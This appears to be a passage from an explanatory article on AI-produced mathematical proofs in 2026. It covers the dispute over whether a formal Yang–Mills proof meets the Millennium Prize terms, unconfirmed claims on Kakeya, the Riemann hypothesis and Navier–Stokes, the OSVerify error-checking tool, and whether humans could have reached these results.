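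The committee later issued a new statement and released the 1,147 pages. It said it had delayed because OpenAI had brought it a claim it "had neither expected nor solicited", and it had felt responsible for checking the claim before distributing it. Woit answered that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so keeping the proof secret only stopped other people from challenging it. The exchange did not settle whether weak existence is enough.

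Witten helped to write the rule, so he would be well placed to settle whether the proof meets the terms of the prize. He told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", though unlikely to change how physicists work. That is a judgement of its importance, which he could hold even if the proof did not qualify.

The committee and Woit could both be right. The committee checked whether the code proves the theorem that OpenAI states in words, and Woit asked whether that theorem is the one the prize problem requires. If he has described the proof correctly, the official text supports him. The theorem could then be true, formally proved and valuable, and still not be half of a Millennium Prize problem. Checking in Lean would not reveal this, because the disagreement is about two texts in English.

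The committee's members were less able to explain why the theorem is true. They would have to understand the 1,147 pages or have someone extract an explanation from the code. Other groups began trying to extract one with AI agents within hours of the code's release.

### Claims that still need checking

OpenAI announced two more results on 26 October. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and the conjecture is that such a set must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had previously proved it for up to three dimensions. The other result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic problem. Many results in computer science assume it is true.

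OpenAI released the AI's output for both results. When Hindustan Times reported on them after a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, experts could only begin to work out what the results meant. Both are best treated as unconfirmed.

Two larger claims followed on 20 November, according to Liu. Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note, and no conventional paper. He and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force. That proof has about 600,000 lines of code. When Liu wrote, they had not released the numerical part, and nobody had independently checked the proof.

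### Machines that look for errors

An AI system that points out specific errors could save human referees a good deal of time. Nie, Ye and colleagues built one called OSVerify, described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One part searches a proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller pieces. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

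Their results support Christiano's view that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. They gave the same fairly weak model research-level proofs from First Proof. When it judged whole solutions, it could tell a wrong one from a right one 68 per cent of the time, given one of each. When it judged specific suspected errors, it could tell a serious one from one that was not serious 90 per cent of the time, again given one of each.

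The number of papers an expert has to read for each correct one she finds is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of papers that are correct, r is the share of wrong papers that the tool rejects and f is the share of correct papers that it rejects by mistake. On the First Proof problems, with f at 5 per cent, OSVerify rejected 58 per cent of the wrong solutions, while letting the same model vote 16 times on each whole solution rejected 36 per cent. If one paper in ten is correct, the expert has to read about five papers for each correct one with OSVerify and about seven with voting.

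Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints. They report that it found nontrivial mistakes in every one, that human experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions survive after revision. The tool is their own, so an outside group should repeat the test, preferably including some sound papers to measure how often it raises false alarms. Liu repeats the claim in his notes, but he is a co-author of OSVerify, so his notes aren't independent support.

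The claim is still plausible, since ordinary human papers contain many repairable mistakes, and so did Perelman's. The claim also makes "no confirmed error in a main result" sound less impressive, because a paper can meet that standard and still have steps that need correcting.

Henry Cohn's essay *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* appeared on 15 September as a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. In software, technical debt is the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts now. According to Nie and colleagues, who cite the essay, Cohn warns that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a great deal of work onto other researchers.

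Tao has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. They let groups of AI agents work on optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, and estimate that they would need months to review the output.

### Had not reached, or could not have reached

Most of these announcements concern results that no human had reached, but nobody has established for any case in 2026 that no human could have reached them. Humans could clearly have reached the First Proof results, because the contributors had already proved them.

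The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten said that if there had been "ten Balabans", the work would have been finished by the 1990s. On that view, people were capable of producing the proof, but too few were willing to do the work. Navier–Stokes is similar. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had a programme for producing breakdowns with a rougher force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI help, had extended it to smooth forces for related equations before OpenAI's announcement.

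Machines can produce more work than people can. The Navier–Stokes run produced the equivalent of about 100 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, more than 3,000 years to read. But human mathematicians also discard a lot of work, and a judge has to assess only the proof that remains.

The length of the formal proof is not a good guide either.

| Result | Lines of code, roughly | Did people have a proof first? |
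|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | 230,000 | no |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | 600,000 | no |
| Yang–Mills, existence | 1 million | no |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | yes, in 1995 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | no |

The Fermat code translates a proof that people already understood, so the code for the Riemann hypothesis might also contain an argument short enough for people to follow. Mathematicians have already found such an argument in a related case. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts. The previous record was about 42 per cent. Claude wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics in the process. Human mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and someone later reached the same figure by a different method.

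If people can condense and explain a proof, they can judge it in the ordinary way, by reading it, even if they might never have found it themselves. There would be stronger evidence that a proof was beyond human reach if Lean accepted it and able mathematicians still could not explain or shorten it after years of trying. The candidates from 2026 are only a few months old, so none of them can have met that test yet.
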